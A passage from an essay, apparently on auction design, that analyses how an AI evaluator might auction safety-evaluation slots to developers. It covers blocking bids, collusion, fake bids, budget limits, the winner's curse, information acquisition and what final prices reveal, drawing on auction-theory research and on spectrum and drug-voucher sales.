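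Beliefs can even decide who wins. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, give a three-company example, which I illustrate here with invented amounts. X, Y and Z each value a slot at 5 million dollars. X and Y are close competitors, and each loses 4 million if the other wins but only 1 million if Z wins. Z loses 3 million if either of them wins, so it bids 8 million. If X and Y each expect the other to win if they don't, both bid 9 million, and one of them wins at that price. If both expect Z to win, they bid only 6 million, and Z wins and pays 6 million. Each set of beliefs proves correct, so the seller can't predict the winner even if it knows every figure.

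A developer may also do better by staying out of the auction. Suppose A and B have no use for a slot, but each would lose 3 million dollars if a newcomer, N, got it. N values the slot at 2 million. A and B would each prefer that the other pay to outbid N. If A stays out, B buys the slot for 2 million to avoid losing 3 million, and A gets the same protection for nothing. The evaluators then spend weeks on B's model, even though B only wanted to delay N.

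The theory grew out of Ukraine's position after the break-up of the Soviet Union, when it had a large nuclear arsenal. Russia and the United States had no use for the weapons but feared who else might buy them, and both gave Ukraine large payments or debt relief as it dismantled them. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) proved that a revenue-maximising seller can collect money from parties that receive nothing. If a sale would harm the other parties enough, the seller earns most by taking their money and selling to nobody. An evaluator that maximised revenue in this way would charge A for leaving B's model untested.

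A modified VCG auction restores truthful bidding. Each developer reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, including outcomes in which a rival wins, and the seller chooses the outcome with the highest total. Suppose A's own value for the slot falls to 2 million dollars, but A would still lose 3 million if B won. The totals are 2 million if A wins, 3 million if B wins (B's 6 million less A's loss), 4 million if C wins and 1 million if D wins, so C gets the slot. Without A, B would have won and the others would have gained 6 million instead of 4 million, so A pays the 2 million difference.

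This is efficient for the four developers, but it is hard to see why an evaluator should want it. If B's clean report wins customers from A, then A's loss is mostly B's gain, and the customers may be better off. A regulator would not normally let a company pay to stop a competitor from having its product tested. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) describes another repair, a second-price auction with entry fees that adjusts each loser's payment by the harm it suffers from the winner's purchase. A would get 3 million dollars if B won, and would no longer care which rival won. But if the seller had to ask A how much harm it would suffer, A would have good reason to exaggerate.

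Making blocking less useful is probably better. If the evaluator sells another slot a month later and no developer may win twice in six months, A can delay B's evaluation by a month but can't prevent it. A shortage of slots makes blocking worth paying for, so the problem would be most serious in the same conditions that make an auction attractive.

### Agreements not to compete

Suppose A persuades B to bid zero. A then pays C's bid of 4 million dollars instead of B's 6 million, and can share the 2 million saving with B. If C and D also join the agreement, A pays only the reserve price of 2 million.

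B can't profit by breaking its promise, because A still bids 9 million. To win, B would have to bid more than that and pay 9 million for a slot worth 6 million to it. In a first-price auction, the agreement is much easier to break profitably, because A saves money only by lowering its own bid. If A bids 4.1 million, B can bid 4.2 million and gain 1.8 million. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) makes this comparison and finds that bidding rings are stable in second-price and ascending auctions but tend to break down in first-price auctions, unless the members have some other way to punish cheating.

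The ring still has to decide which member should win and how to compensate the others. A few developers that meet regularly to discuss safety could do this easily, perhaps by taking turns. A limit of one slot per developer every six months makes turn-taking look innocent, because the limit would make winners rotate even without collusion.

Collusion does less damage here than in a sale meant to raise money. A still gets the slot, and the evaluator still receives its flat fee from a fund. But the fund loses money it could have spent on training evaluators, and the price no longer shows how much the runner-up wanted the slot. A higher reserve price limits the loss. At a reserve of 5 million, A would save at most 1 million by colluding, but the slot would go unsold if A were absent and B valued it at 4.9 million. Competition law is the main deterrent, and the organiser could also require each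 bidder to certify that it had not discussed its bid with anyone outside the company.

### A seller that invents a bid

Vickrey's worry about fake bids matters even if the seller is honest. If A suspects that the seller will invent a bid of $8.9 million, A expects to pay nearly its full $9 million. For A, the auction then works like a first-price auction, so A should bid less than its value.

Jeff Purser, a former stamp auctioneer in Connecticut, told Lucking-Reiley that he had promised mail bidders the usual second-price rule, but charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot when a bank loan was due. He corrected the invoices and later left the business. Bidders know about this temptation, and one experienced collector said he bid less in mail sales and didn't bid with companies he distrusted.

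In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990), Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn had already proposed this fear as one answer. Their other answer was that a truthful bid reveals information that third parties can exploit. If the evaluator learns that A would have paid 9 million for a slot it got for 6 million, the evaluator knows how much more it could charge A for a follow-up. A could protect itself by bidding below 9 million.

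*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models a seller who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules in any way that no single bidder would detect. An auction is *credible* if the seller still does best by following the rules. A second-price auction is not credible, because a bidder that offers $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether anyone really bid $99, so the seller can profit by inventing that bid. Akbarpour and Li proved that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three desirable properties.

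| Format | One round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof covers auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders' private values come independently from the same distribution. The ascending auction passes even though sellers can invent bids there too, because the seller doesn't know when the real bidder will quit. Suppose the slot costs 2 million dollars to staff and the seller thinks A's value is equally likely to be anything up to 10 million. When B drops out at 6 million, the seller can stop and make a profit of 4 million. If it pretends that someone is still bidding until the price reaches 7 million, there is a one-in-four chance that A quits and the slot goes unsold, so its average profit falls to 3.75 million.

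This deterrent works only if the reserve price is high enough. If the last rival dropped out at 4 million, the seller could raise its average profit from 2 million to about 2.7 million by pretending that a rival was still bidding until the price reached 6 million. A reserve of 6 million, which maximises revenue in this example, removes that temptation. An evaluator that sets a modest reserve of 2 million for public-spirited reasons would have to convince bidders that it has no interest in extra revenue. A flat fee from a fund would help, as long as whoever runs the auction doesn't gain from a higher price.

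Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, found that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible when only the seller knows its own costs, while the ascending auction can remain credible. Evaluators know things about their costs that bidders don't, such as what other work their staff could be doing.

Distrust helped push online advertising away from second-price auctions. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 industry newsletter that described exchanges raising their price floors after the bids came in, which let them "make extra cash off unsuspecting buyers". Between 2017 and 2019, most of the large exchanges for display adverts, including Google's, switched to first-price auctions. They also switched because websites had begun to offer the same advertising space through several exchanges at once, and a second price in one exchange means little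 when the winner must then compete against winners from others.

An evaluator has remedies that an advertising exchange doesn't, because it would have a few well-known bidders and perhaps two or three auctions a year. It could publish the reserve in advance so that it couldn't raise the reserve later. It could also open every bid in front of all the bidders, which would rule out fake bids from invented companies. But then every developer would know its rivals' bids, and the bids would soon become public, which would create signalling problems.

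*Cryptographic commitments* let A check the price without this exposure. Each developer combines its bid with a long random number and runs both through a function that produces a short code. The code doesn't reveal the bid, and the developer can't later find a different bid that fits it. Every developer publishes its code before the deadline, then sends its bid and random number to the seller. After the auction, the seller shows A the second-highest bid and its random number, and A checks that they produce one of the published codes. A learns what B bid, which it would have learned from the price anyway, and nobody else sees either bid.

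A dishonest seller could still have accomplices submit several codes and reveal only the bid that turned out most useful. In anonymous online auctions, the usual defence is a deposit that bidders forfeit if they don't reveal their bids. With evaluation slots, the seller can publish the list of admitted developers and allow one code each. This doesn't stop a real developer from bidding high as a favour to the seller, though that developer would risk winning.

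### Developers short of money

If a developer can't afford its full value for a slot, its best bid in a second-price auction is its entire budget. This is still a dominant strategy, but the bid no longer shows how much the developer values the slot.

Che and Gale showed in *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (1998) that budget limits also create an exception to Vickrey's finding that first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average. Bids are lower in a first-price auction, so budgets constrain fewer bidders. Under fairly general conditions, the first-price auction therefore raises more money on average, and items are more likely to go to the bidders that value them most.

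Suppose A has only 7 million dollars to spend, and B's value is 8 million instead of 6 million. In a second-price auction A bids 7 million and B bids 8 million, so B wins although A values the slot more. In a first-price auction where both follow Vickrey's rule for four bidders and bid three-quarters of their values, A bids 6.75 million, which it can afford, and beats B's 6 million. (The seller happens to get slightly less in this case, 6.75 million instead of 7 million. Che and Gale's revenue result is about averages.)

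A few million dollars is trivial for the largest AI companies, although a safety team with a fixed annual budget may have less to spend than its company does. A small developer could have too little money to bid its value. A start-up with a capable model and 3 million dollars to spare would lose to B even if an evaluation were worth 20 million to it. A first-price auction wouldn't help a company that far behind. The seller could let small developers pay in instalments, or give them a half-price credit, which would let the start-up bid 6 million dollars and never pay more than 3 million. But a credit would also favour small developers that have plenty of money, so the seller would need a way to check which ones are short of it.

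### Do people bid their values when they should?

Even when all the conditions hold, people in laboratory experiments often bid more than their value. In *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (1987), Kagel, Harstad and Levin told each participant what an item was worth to them and let the winner keep the difference between that value and the price. Truthful bidding was a dominant strategy, yet second-price auctions produced prices about 11% higher than truthful bids would have. In ascending auctions with the same kind of values, prices soon settled close to the truthful level.

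The mistake persists partly because it rarely costs anything. Suppose B values a slot at 6 million dollars but bids 11% more than that, against three truthful rivals whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 million. The extra 660,000 dollars changes the result only about 8% of the time and costs B about 27,000 dollars per auction on average. Otherwise, B gets the same result as it would with a truthful bid, and may conclude that its bidding is fine.

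Li offered a deeper explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the point where a bidder might depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. In an ascending auction, a developer with a value of 9 million has such a strategy, which is to stay in until the price reaches 9 million. If it stays in at 7 million, the worst it can do is gain nothing, which is also the best it can do by quitting. In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding 9 million is to gain nothing, but the best result of bidding 11 million is to win at a very low price and gain almost 9 million. To see why 9 million is still the better bid, the developer has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

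Li tested this on 144 participants in groups of four. Each participant's value combined an amount common to the group with a private adjustment of up to $20. Half of the groups began with ten sealed second-price auctions and half with ten ascending ones. Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully. In the first five rounds, the average gap was about $8 in sealed auctions and $3 in ascending ones. In the next five, the averages were about $5 and $2. Participants improved in both formats, but sealed bidding in the second five rounds was still less accurate than ascending bidding in the first five.

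A developer bidding millions of dollars would have lawyers and probably an auction economist, and the proof that truthful bidding is best takes a few minutes to explain, so the 11% figure seems a poor forecast for evaluation slots. Experience alone is less reassuring than advice. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012), in *Behavior in Second-price Auctions by Highly Experienced eBay Buyers and Sellers*, found that only about one in five of these traders' bids matched the bidder's value. Unlike students, they underbid about as often as they overbid, so a seller couldn't correct for the error. Large companies have also made expensive mistakes in high-stakes auctions, as Deutsche Telekom did in 2000, though its auction was far more complicated than a sale of one slot.

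Good advice would make other departures from truthful bidding more likely. A student in a laboratory experiment has no reputation to protect, no rival to block and no one to collude with. An auction economist working for A would tell it to bid its value, but then ask who might see the bid, what would happen if B won, and whether the seller was trustworthy.

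## How sealed bids leave uncertain developers without guidance

So far we have assumed that each developer knows what a slot is worth to it. A real developer may have to estimate this, and its rivals may know things that would change its estimate. In a sealed auction, it has to bid before it can learn any of those things. It can still bid sensibly, but it needs a more complicated rule than bidding its own estimate, and it can lose money even when it follows that rule.

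### What developers have in common

Some factors that determine a slot's value are the same for every developer. Stricter tests raise everyone's fault probability. If regulators and customers don't trust the evaluator's reports, a clean report is worth little to any developer, and a published fault probably does little damage. Other factors are specific to each developer, such as the flaws in its model, the contracts it hopes to win and what an incident would cost it.

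The shared unknowns can greatly change what a slot is worth to a developer. If a clean report brought in $4 million instead of $10 million, A's value for the slot would fall from $9 million to $3.24 million, and D wouldn't want it at all.

A shared unknown makes values interdependent only if developers know different things about it. If nobody has inside information on how customers will treat a report, no developer can learn anything about it from its rivals. But one developer may have worked with the evaluator and know how hard its tests are, while another may have talked to the officials who buy AI systems for a government. Each would revise its estimate if it heard what the other knew. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), bidders' values in most real auctions have both a private and a common part.

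### The winner's curse

The problem is easiest to see when the whole value is shared. Suppose three developers each have one piece of information about a slot, summarised as a number called a *signal*. Each signal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, regardless of the others. The slot's value, in millions of dollars, is the average of the three signals, whichever developer gets it. If the signals are 0, 3 and 9, the slot is worth $4 million. These figures are invented, like those in the running example.

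If each developer bids its best estimate of the slot's value, the winner can overpay. Each knows its own signal and expects 6 from each rival, so the developer with a signal of 9 bids (9 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7 million. The other two bid 5 million and 4 million. The winner pays the second-highest bid, 5 million, for a slot worth 4 million and loses 1 million.

Each estimate was reasonable given what the developer knew. But a developer with a signal of 9 wins only if both rivals have lower signals, and in those cases the rivals' signals average 4.5 instead of 6. The slot is then worth 6 million on average instead of 7 million. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The bidder with the most optimistic information tends to win, so winning is evidence that the slot is worth less than the bidder estimated. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, cite petroleum engineers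 who blamed the winner's curse for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

In this example, the curse reduces the winner's average profit to zero. With naive bids, the price averages 6 million, the same as the average value of a slot. On average, winners make money if their signals are above 9 and lose money if they are below 9.

### How to bid when rivals know something

A developer can protect itself by bidding what the slot would be worth if its strongest rival had the same signal. Suppose its signal is *x*. If the strongest rival also has *x*, the third signal is between 0 and *x* and averages *x*/2. The bid is therefore (*x* + *x* + *x*/2)/3, or five-sixths of *x*.

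To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose both rivals bid five-sixths of their signals, and let *y* be the higher of the two. A developer that wins pays 5*y*/6. The slot is worth (*x* + *y* + *y*/2)/3 on average, so the average gain is

*x*/3 + *y*/2 − 5*y*/6 = (*x* − *y*)/3.

The developer wants to win when *x* is greater than *y* and lose when *x* is smaller, and a bid of 5*x*/6 achieves this. With signals of 0, 3 and 9, the bids are 0, 2.5 and 7.5 million. The winner pays 2.5 million and gains 1.5 million.

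This bid is no longer guaranteed to be the best response to whatever rivals bid, so the auction loses the main advantage of the second-price rule. If both rivals bid naively, a developer with a signal of 9 gains about $130,000 on average by bidding $7.5 million, but about $330,000 by bidding more than $8 million, which is certain to win. To bid well, the developer has to know how its rivals interpret their own information, whereas with private values it could ignore them.

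The developer with the least information is in the worst position. Suppose a newcomer with no signal joins the three others, who still bid five-sixths of their signals. If it wins, it pays five-sixths of the highest signal for a slot worth, on average, two-thirds of that signal. Any bid that might win therefore loses money on average, so the newcomer should stay out. Milgrom and Weber proved a more general version for a bidder whose strongest rivals already know everything it knows. A real newcomer would also have private reasons to want a slot, such as a contract that requires an evaluation, so it might still bid, but cautiously. The evaluator might then seldom test models from the companies it knows least about.

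### Watching a rival drop out

Suppose the seller raises the price continuously and everyone can see when a developer drops out for good. At first, each developer stays in until the price reaches its own signal, *x*. If both rivals quit at price *p*, their signals must both be *p*, so the slot would be worth (*x* + 2*p*)/3, which is more than *p* as long as *x* is more than *p*.

The developer with a signal of 0 quits immediately, so the other two learn its signal. Each of them then stays in until the price reaches what the slot would be worth if the other's signal equaled its own, which is (2*x* + 0)/3 for a signal of *x*. The developer with a signal of 3 quits at 2 million, and the one with a signal of 9, which would have stayed in until 6 million, wins at that price.

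| Method | Signal 0 | Signal 3 | Signal 9 | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, naive bids | Bids 4 | Bids 5 | Bids 7 | 5 | −1 |
| Sealed, equilibrium bids | Bids 0 | Bids 2.5 | Bids 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ascending, equilibrium | Quits at 0 | Quits at 2 | Would quit at 6 | 2 | 2 |

The price is lower in the ascending auction because the first exit revealed that the lowest signal was below 1.5. In the sealed auction, the middle developer couldn't see this and had to assume that the lowest signal was about 1.5, half its own. If the lowest signal had been 2.4, the ascending price would have been 2.8 million, compared with 2.5 million in the sealed auction. These differences cancel out over many auctions, and both formats bring in 5 million on average.

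The winner of an ascending auction never loses money, because it always gains exactly a third of the gap between its own signal and the runner-up's. In the sealed auction, the winner gains that amount only on average. If the signals are 0, 8 and 9, the slot is worth 5.67 million but the sealed price is 6.67 million, so the winner loses 1 million even though everyone has bid correctly. The ascending price would be 5.33 million. A safety team that has to justify the purchase to its finance department might care more about avoiding a loss than about the average price.

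With only two developers, a sealed second-price auction and an ascending auction give the same price. The first exit ends the ascending auction, so nobody can use what it reveals. If the developers have signals of 3 million and 9 million and the slot is worth their average, the price is 3 million in both formats. An evaluator that expects only two serious bidders would therefore gain no price discovery from an ascending auction.

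### When ascending auctions raise more money

Average revenue is equal in the example because the signals are independent. Milgrom and Weber proved that an ascending auction raises at least as much revenue on average as a sealed second-price auction if the signals are *affiliated*, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. Independent signals are the borderline case of affiliation, which is why the two auctions can tie. The theorem also assumes a single item, bidders who are alike except for their signals and care only about average gains, and that every bidder sees when another drops out.

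Developers' estimates of a slot's value are plausibly affiliated, meaning that a high estimate by one makes high estimates by the others more likely. If regulators are about to give outside reports real weight, for example, several developers will probably have heard encouraging things. Suppose a slot is worth the same unknown amount to three developers, anywhere in a wide range, and each developer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $6 million of the true value. In equilibrium, the price averages $2 million below the true value in a sealed second-price auction and $1.5 million below it in an ascending auction, so the ascending auction earns the seller half a million dollars more.

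Milgrom (2020) explains the result in *Auction Research Evolving* through what he and Weber called the *linkage principle*. A bidder profits less from its private information if the price tends to rise when its own signal is high. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the price doesn't depend on rivals' information. In a sealed second-price auction, the price depends on the runner-up's signal, and in an ascending auction it depends on every loser's signal. The losers' signals tend to be high when the winner's is high if bidders' signals are affiliated, but if they are independent, this link disappears and the ranking of the auction formats no longer holds.

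Teytelboym, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Discovering Auctions* that the principle need not hold when a seller offers multiple units. The winner's curse, however, gets worse with several slots. Ausubel, in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, finds that the Vickrey rule for several units suffers from a generalised version of it. To win a second slot, a developer must beat more of its rivals' bids than to win one, so winning the second is stronger evidence that slots are worth less than it thought. A developer that understands this will bid less for the second slot, which may then go to someone who values it less.

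A developer choosing among several slots also needs to know which it can afford. Milgrom describes sealed sales of mineral rights in the United States and radio spectrum in Australia, where bidders with fixed budgets bid high for a few items and little or nothing for the rest. They often guessed wrong about which items they could win, and many items drew only very low bids. If METR and Apollo Research sold slots by sealed bid on the same day, developers could crowd into one auction and leave the other nearly empty.

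### What the seller could simply publish

An evaluator can reduce some of the uncertainty without changing the auction by telling every bidder how strict its tests are. Milgrom and Weber proved that, under the same assumptions, a seller raises its expected price by committing to publish everything it knows, whether good or bad. Publishing only good news does no better, because bidders who know the policy treat silence as a bad sign. Bad news may deter some bidders if the reserve price is fixed, so the seller should adjust the reserve to match its announcement.

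For an evaluation slot, useful information might include how many earlier models failed each kind of test, how severe the faults were and which government bodies had relied on the reports. The evaluator would have to keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Regulators could help by saying in advance how much weight they would give a report. These disclosures would probably help uncertain developers more than an ascending auction, and would help a newcomer as much as an established company. But they can't give bidders information that only their rivals have.

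### Getting the slot to whoever values it most

When a slot is worth the same to everyone, it makes no difference to the developers' combined gain who wins. In practice, the value also has a private part, and then sealed bids can send the slot to the wrong developer. ("Wrong" here means only that another developer values it more. The public may prefer a third.)

Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, give an example, scaled here to millions of dollars. Developers J and K each have a signal of 4, and L has a signal *z*:

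- J's value is 6 + *z*/4.
- K's value is 5 + *z*/2.
- L's value is *z*.

If *z* is 2, J values the slot most, at 6.5 million against K's 6 million. If *z* is 6, K values it most, at 8 million against J's 7.5 million. But in a sealed second-price auction, neither J nor K can adjust its bid to *z*, so whichever bids higher in one case also bids higher in the other. Dasgupta and Maskin note that, under their conditions, the ordinary second-price auction is efficient with two bidders, so the inefficiency arises only with three or more.

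Their solution is to let each developer submit a *contingent bid*, a schedule of what it would pay depending on what the slot turns out to be worth to its rivals. From its own signal, J can work out that its value is 3.5 million plus half of K's. K's value is 3.5 million plus a quarter of J's and seven-sixteenths of L's. L just bids *z*. If *z* is 6, the only values that fit all three schedules are 7.5 million for J, 8 million for K and 6 million for L, so K wins. K pays 7 million, the lowest fixed bid with which it would still have won, because J's schedule also gives 7 million when K's value is 7 million.

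As in the ordinary second-price auction, a winner can't lower its price by changing its own bid. But submitting an accurate schedule is best only if the others do the same, so it is an equilibrium and not a dominant strategy. Chung and Ely (2019) point out that nobody had shown such extensions of the VCG rule to be as robust as the original. A developer's board also seems unlikely to approve a bid that depends on a competitor's, such as "3.5 million plus half of our competitor's figure".

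The method also requires that, when two bidders are tied for the highest value, one bidder's private news changes that bidder's own value more than the other's. This condition could easily fail for evaluation slots. If a clean report is worth an extra $1 million, A's value for a slot rises by $960,000 but D's rises by only $640,000, because A is more likely to get a clean report. Private news that D had about how customers would treat reports would therefore matter more to A than to D. If the two were also nearly tied, perhaps because D had more to gain from early warning, good news would make D want the slot more but make A the better recipient. D would then have a reason to hide the news, and no auction could guarantee that D would reveal it.

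Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found a more basic limit. It arises when a bidder's private information has more than one part. Suppose J's value is its own private benefit plus everything that J and K know about the shared benefit, and K's value works the same way. K has a private benefit of 3 million and knows of 2 million in shared benefit. Compare two situations:

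- J has a private benefit of 6 million and knows of 1 million in shared benefit. J values the slot at 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 million and K at 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 million, so J should win.
- J has a private benefit of 1 million and knows of 6 million in shared benefit. J still values the slot at 9 million, but K now values it at 11 million, so K should win.

J's own value is the same in both situations, so it would make the same choices in both under any auction rules, and no auction can reliably get it to reveal which situation is real. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that when bidders' signals are independent, full efficiency is impossible even if rivals' information has only a tiny effect on each bidder's value. Little is lost in that case, though, because the slot goes to the wrong developer only if the two values are almost equal. The loss could be large if most of a slot's value depended on how outsiders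 would treat the report.

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, noticed that such results depend on the unstated assumption that bidders never observe what the outcome was worth to them. He showed that an efficient mechanism exists when bidders can observe this and report it before final payments are set. A seller of evaluation slots could in principle settle part of the payment a year later, when the winning developer knows whether customers cared about its report. The seller would still have to rely on the developer's account of what it had gained.

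### Paying to find out

A developer can also be unsure of something that no rival could tell it. Suppose developer M hasn't tested its new model properly. It thinks the model's fault probability is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.36, which would make a slot worth $9 million or $1 million to it, for an average of $5 million. Thorough internal tests would cost $700,000 and show which probability is right. Each of M's three rivals knows its own value for a slot, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10 million.

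In a sealed auction, M has to decide whether to run tests without knowing how strong the competition is. Without tests, it bids $5 million and gains about $156,000 on average. With tests, it bids either $9 million or $1 million and gains about $820,000 on average, before paying for the tests. The difference of about $664,000 is less than the tests cost, so M bids without knowing how risky its model is.

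In an ascending auction, M can wait. When the price reaches 5 million, the value of testing depends on how many rivals are left:

- With all three still in, tests would bring M about $256,000 on average.
- With two left, they would bring about $427,000.
- With one left, they would bring $800,000, so M pays for them.

If M then finds that its value is 9 million, it keeps bidding, and if it finds that its value is 1 million, it drops out. M can even stay in without testing its value until the price reaches about 5.4 million, which is more than its average value, in case a second rival drops out.

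Compte and Jehiel (2005), in *Auctions and Information Acquisition*, proved that this pattern is general. With enough bidders, uninformed ones never pay to learn their values in a sealed second-price auction, because they will probably lose anyway. In an ascending auction, some do learn, because there is always some chance that the competition turns out to be weak. With enough bidders, the seller also earns more in the ascending auction, partly because uninformed bidders stay in longer to see what happens. In one numerical case, with learning costs at 5% of the average value and many uninformed bidders, this waiting alone raises revenue by at least 2.8%. These results don't involve the winner's curse, since rivals' information doesn't affect a bidder's value in the model.

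The advantage would probably be smaller for frontier developers, because there are few of them. With only one or two rivals, M would gain $800,000 from testing even before a sealed auction, and would pay for the tests. The revenue result also doesn't cover auctions with few bidders. A developer that tests its model and finds a low value drops out early, which can reduce the price.

Bidders in the auction must see how many rivals remain. Compte and Jehiel show that seeing only the rising price can't encourage them to pay for information, because a higher price is never good news about their chances. The seller can publish the number of remaining bidders without naming them, which would also limit what outsiders learn about each company. The auction must also leave time for the tests. A price that rises from 0 to 6 million in an afternoon is no use to a developer whose tests take three weeks.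 Compte and Jehiel's alternative is to hold two rounds of sealed bids, with the two highest bidders from the first round advancing to the second after a break long enough for them to investigate.

The auction format may also affect what developers investigate. In *Information acquisition in auctions*, Hernando-Veciana (2009) studied a bidder whose rivals can see whether it has gathered information. He found that a sealed second-price auction may encourage more research into the common part of the value, and less into the private part, than an ascending auction does. He also found that the opposite balance may be better for both efficiency and revenue. For evaluation slots, the sealed format would then lead developers to spend more effort studying how regulators will read the report and less studying their own models.

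The public has reason to want M to test its model even if M wins no slot, because the tests might find a dangerous fault. But even an ascending auction gives M no reason to test if strong rivals stay in. The seller could require every developer to complete a standard set of internal tests before bidding. Some developers would then pay for tests and win nothing, and a few might decide not to bid, but those that did bid would have a better idea of their own fault probability.

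## What the final price tells evaluators, funders and regulators

Evaluators, funders and regulators also lack information. Evaluators have to decide whether to train more staff, funders whether to pay for it, and regulators which models to worry about. All of them would look at what the last slot sold for. They could use that price to estimate what one more slot would be worth to developers, but they would learn very little from it about how risky anyone's model is.

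### What a price of 6 million dollars means

In the running example, A pays B's bid of 6 million dollars. If every developer has bid its value, an outsider who knows the winner and the price can conclude that A values the slot at 6 million or more, one other developer values it at exactly 6 million, and the rest value it at 6 million or less. An outsider who thinks values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 million would guess 8 million for A, but any value from 6 to 10 million would be equally likely.

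Risk affects the price only through the runner-up's bid. Suppose the runner-up, B, discovers new problems and its fault probability rises from 0.16 to 0.20. B's value for the slot, and therefore the price, falls by 1 million dollars to 5 million, even though no model has become safer. Other changes can move the price in misleading ways or not change it at all.

| Change from the original setting | Price ($ million) |
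|---|---|
| No change | 6 |
| B's fault probability rises from 0.16 to 0.20 | 5 |
| A's fault probability rises from 0.04 to 0.15 | 6 |
| D's fault probability rises from 0.36 to 0.90 | 6 |
| A clean report becomes worth 15 million to every developer instead of 10 million | 10.2 |

When findings are confidential and liability is strong, riskier developers bid more, so a higher price is at least weak evidence of more risk. But if D's fault probability rose from 0.36 to 0.60 in that setting, D would still win and the price would still be C's bid of 22 million.

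### How noisy one sale is

Prices would also vary from sale to sale by chance. If *n* bidders draw their values independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the second-highest value has a mean of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) and a variance of 2(*n* − 1)/((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)). With four bidders, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With ten bidders, they are 0.82 and 0.11.

For values between 0 and 10 million dollars, four bidders produce an average price of 6 million, but more than a third of sales end below 4 million or above 8 million. The average also depends on how many developers bid, and it falls to 5 million if one of the four stays away, even though the others want slots as much as before.

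Suppose every developer's value for a slot rises by half, perhaps because governments start to rely on evaluators' reports. An outsider would need prices from about six sales before the change and six after it to see a difference of two standard errors. At three auctions a year, that takes four years. A 10% rise would take about 100 sales on each side to detect.

These figures assume that values are drawn afresh for each auction. But the same few developers would bid repeatedly, with similar values, so prices would vary less. Those prices would then mostly reflect one runner-up's circumstances, and an outsider might learn little more about the industry from ten similar prices than from one.

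A reserve price hides some of the information in the bids. When a slot sells at exactly the reserve, outsiders learn only that one developer was willing to pay that much and the others weren't. With four bidders, this happens in under 3% of auctions when the reserve is 2 million dollars and in 25% when it is 5 million. At the higher reserve, another 6% of auctions end without a sale, and the average price of the slots sold rises from 6 million to about 6.5 million, although demand hasn't changed.

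### New Zealand's spectrum sales

New Zealand gained the power to sell radio spectrum rights in 1989 and began with sealed second-price tenders. Both the winning bids and the prices became public. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* repeats two results from McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994): one bidder offered NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another offered NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The government had set no reserve price, and according to McAfee, the public thought the government had sold the rights for less than they were worth.

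The government probably lost less than the gap suggests. In a first-price auction, the winner would have bid less than NZ$7 million, especially if it expected so little competition. But the sale shows how far a second price can be from the winner's value, since the winning bid was 1,400 times the price.

McAfee also lists the results for seven similar television licences. The winning bids totalled about NZ$9.4 million and the prices NZ$2.3 million. Five of the seven prices were NZ$401,000 because one bidder, the Totalisator Agency Board, had bid that amount on six licences. The matching prices therefore reflected one bidder's figure rather than a settled market. The Board won only one licence, for NZ$100,000. The one licence it hadn't bid on went to a company that bid NZ$255,124, so the Board would have won it with its usual bid. If several evaluators held separate sealed auctions on the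 same day, B could set the price in most of them in the same way.

Prices seem to have been reasonable where there was enough competition. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, adjusted for demographic differences and found that New Zealand's cellular licences sold for very similar prices to American ones, which were sold by ascending auction. Cave, in *Past Present Future Spectrum Auctions*, likewise links unexpectedly low second prices to bands that few bidders wanted.

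New Zealand held its first ascending auction in 1996. Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions* says that one advantage of this format is that bidders "obtain full market information". Later sales also had reserve prices, which prevented embarrassing results but could hide what bidders were willing to pay. In 2013–14 the government offered nine interchangeable blocks of mobile spectrum, with an initial limit of three per bidder. It set the reserve and the limits so that all three existing operators could take part. Starling, an official interviewed in Critical Comms' *Len Starling, Radio Spectrum Management*, said that eight blocks sold at the reserve of NZ$22 million each. One operator had asked for only two, so the ninth went to a supplementary round, where it sold for NZ$83 million. The first eight prices therefore understated what a bidder would pay for another block by a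 factor of nearly four.

### Twelve years of voucher prices

Companies in the United States can buy faster drug reviews, which are closer to evaluation slots than radio licences are. Congress created priority review vouchers in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) awards one to a company that wins approval for a treatment for a neglected disease or a rare childhood disease, or for a medical countermeasure. According to a Duke University page maintained by David Ridley, one of the scheme's inventors, the holder can have another drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten, or sell the voucher to another company. Most sales appear to be private deals, so the price lies somewhere between the voucher's value to the seller and its value to the buyer.

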